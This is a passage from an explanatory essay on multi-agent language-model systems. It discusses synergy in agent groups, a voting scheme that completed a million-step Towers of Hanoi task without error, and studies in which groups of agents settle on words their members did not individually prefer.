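The whole-minus-parts measure showed signs of synergy under all three. The evidence is less clear for any particular group. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual significance test on their own, which is below the 5% or so expected by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from combining the results of hundreds of groups and from a second measure, applied to pairs of agents.

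The agents' differences became useful for the goal only with the third set of instructions. The agents kept to distinct roles, and the guesses of three agents taken together helped predict how far the whole group would be from the target. But these groups did not win significantly more often than the others. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups high in both tended to do better. That fits the navigation team on the *Palau*, whose members had different jobs and overlapping knowledge.

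These results are evidence about whether a whole can have a property that no part has, but they don't show whether ten agents play better than one. In preliminary tests, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so a group of 15 had just over a third the odds of a group of three. Riedl also warns against taking synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought or consciousness, so the results don't address the fourth claim.

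The personas illustrate the imitation problem. One agent explained that it liked to start near the middle because of its experience with rounding up cattle. That experience came from the prompt, though the remark sounds like an individual bringing its own background to the team. Of the four other models tested, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, mostly failed to escape the cycle of overshooting. Agents running Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck in endless loops as they tried to work out what the others were thinking.

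### A million moves without a mistake

Long tasks are hard for a single agent because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used many agents to overcome this problem on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Earlier tests had found that the reasoning models of the time usually failed with more than five or six disks.

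Their system gives each move to fresh agents, which see only what they need for that move. Several agents answer independently, and the system accepts a move once it has *k* more votes than any other. It also throws away replies that show signs of trouble, such as the wrong format, since an agent that garbles its answer may have garbled its reasoning too. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the correct move wins with probability

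*p*ᵏ/(*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If each agent is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a million. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is then only 34%. Requiring a lead of four votes raises it to about 99%. The actual system completed the task without an error, using fairly small models from 2025 that were not trained to reason at length.

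The formula assumes that the right move is always the model's most likely answer. If a wrong move were most likely in even one of the million positions, more votes would make that mistake more certain. This could easily happen in messier work, because copies of a model have the same weaknesses. It evidently did not happen here, where the rules are simple and every position resembles the others.

The result also shows that the levels of the ladder depend on what counts as an answer. An agent with a 1% error rate per move would complete the whole sequence with a probability of less than one in 10⁴⁵⁰⁰, so even an astronomical number of separate attempts would almost certainly all fail. Agents that vote on each move can therefore beat pass@n for complete solutions, even though they never discuss anything. Their only connection is that each move starts from the position the last vote produced.

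Meyerson and colleagues call this a multi-agent advantage, and it does support the claim that a whole can outperform its parts, at least when the task is to carry out a long procedure. But the comparison did not use equal budgets. The agents also followed steps defined in advance, like the assembly line whose engineer had worked out every step, and the researchers leave the automatic discovery of good steps as an open question. They acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle, which they chose to test reliability. For many jobs, such as processing tax returns, a system that reliably carried out steps somebody else had defined would be valuable enough.

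### Groups that overrule their members

Interaction can also change what a group does without making it better or worse at solving a problem. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, paired agents at random and had each choose one of two words. They gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. Neither word was correct, and the agents weren't told to agree as a whole group, but nearly every group eventually settled on one word.

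Running thousands of agents through millions of encounters would have been far too expensive. But with two words and five remembered encounters, an agent's memory can be in only 1,365 states. For each state, the researchers asked each model once how likely it was to choose each word, then used the stored answers to simulate large groups. In smaller groups, these simulations closely matched runs in which agents called the model every time.

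The experiments covered four models and eleven pairs of words, chosen because models often treat the words in them unequally. Some groups exaggerated a preference their members started with, some developed a preference their members lacked, and, most surprisingly, some reversed their members' preference. Agents running Llama 3.1 initially favoured "straight" over "gay", for example, but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". Results also varied by model. All four models started out almost neutral between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

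A simplified example shows how a reversal is possible. Suppose agents remember only their last partner's word. With an empty memory, 60% of them choose A. After meeting a partner who said A, an agent says A with a probability of 0.7, but after meeting one who said B, it says A with a probability of only 0.1. If *x* is the share choosing A in one round, the share in the next is

0.7*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.1 + 0.6*x*.

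A's share starts at 60%, falls to 46%, then to about 38%, and eventually to 25%. The agents initially prefer A, but they respond more strongly to B, and in a long game these responses matter more than the initial preference. Someone who tested one agent with an empty memory would predict the wrong winner.

Group size also made a large difference. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 59.9% of the time. This rose to 72.0% for groups of ten, 98.1% for groups of 100, and practically 100% for groups of 1,000. A few early coincidences can decide the outcome in a small group, but they cancel out in a large one, so the model's built-in tendencies decide it instead. For some models and words, the outcome was already certain with two agents, while for others chance still affected it with nearly 10,000.

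Flint and colleagues call these outcomes "collective misalignment", meaning a departure from what the agents individually prefer, not from human values. Their experiment is clear evidence that a group can have a property that none of its members has, but it does not show that groups are more capable, because the task had no right answer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well favour different words. A developer who wants to know what a thousand copies of a new model will settle on would have to test or simulate groups of about that size, because the behaviour of a single agent or a group of ten does not reliably predict it.
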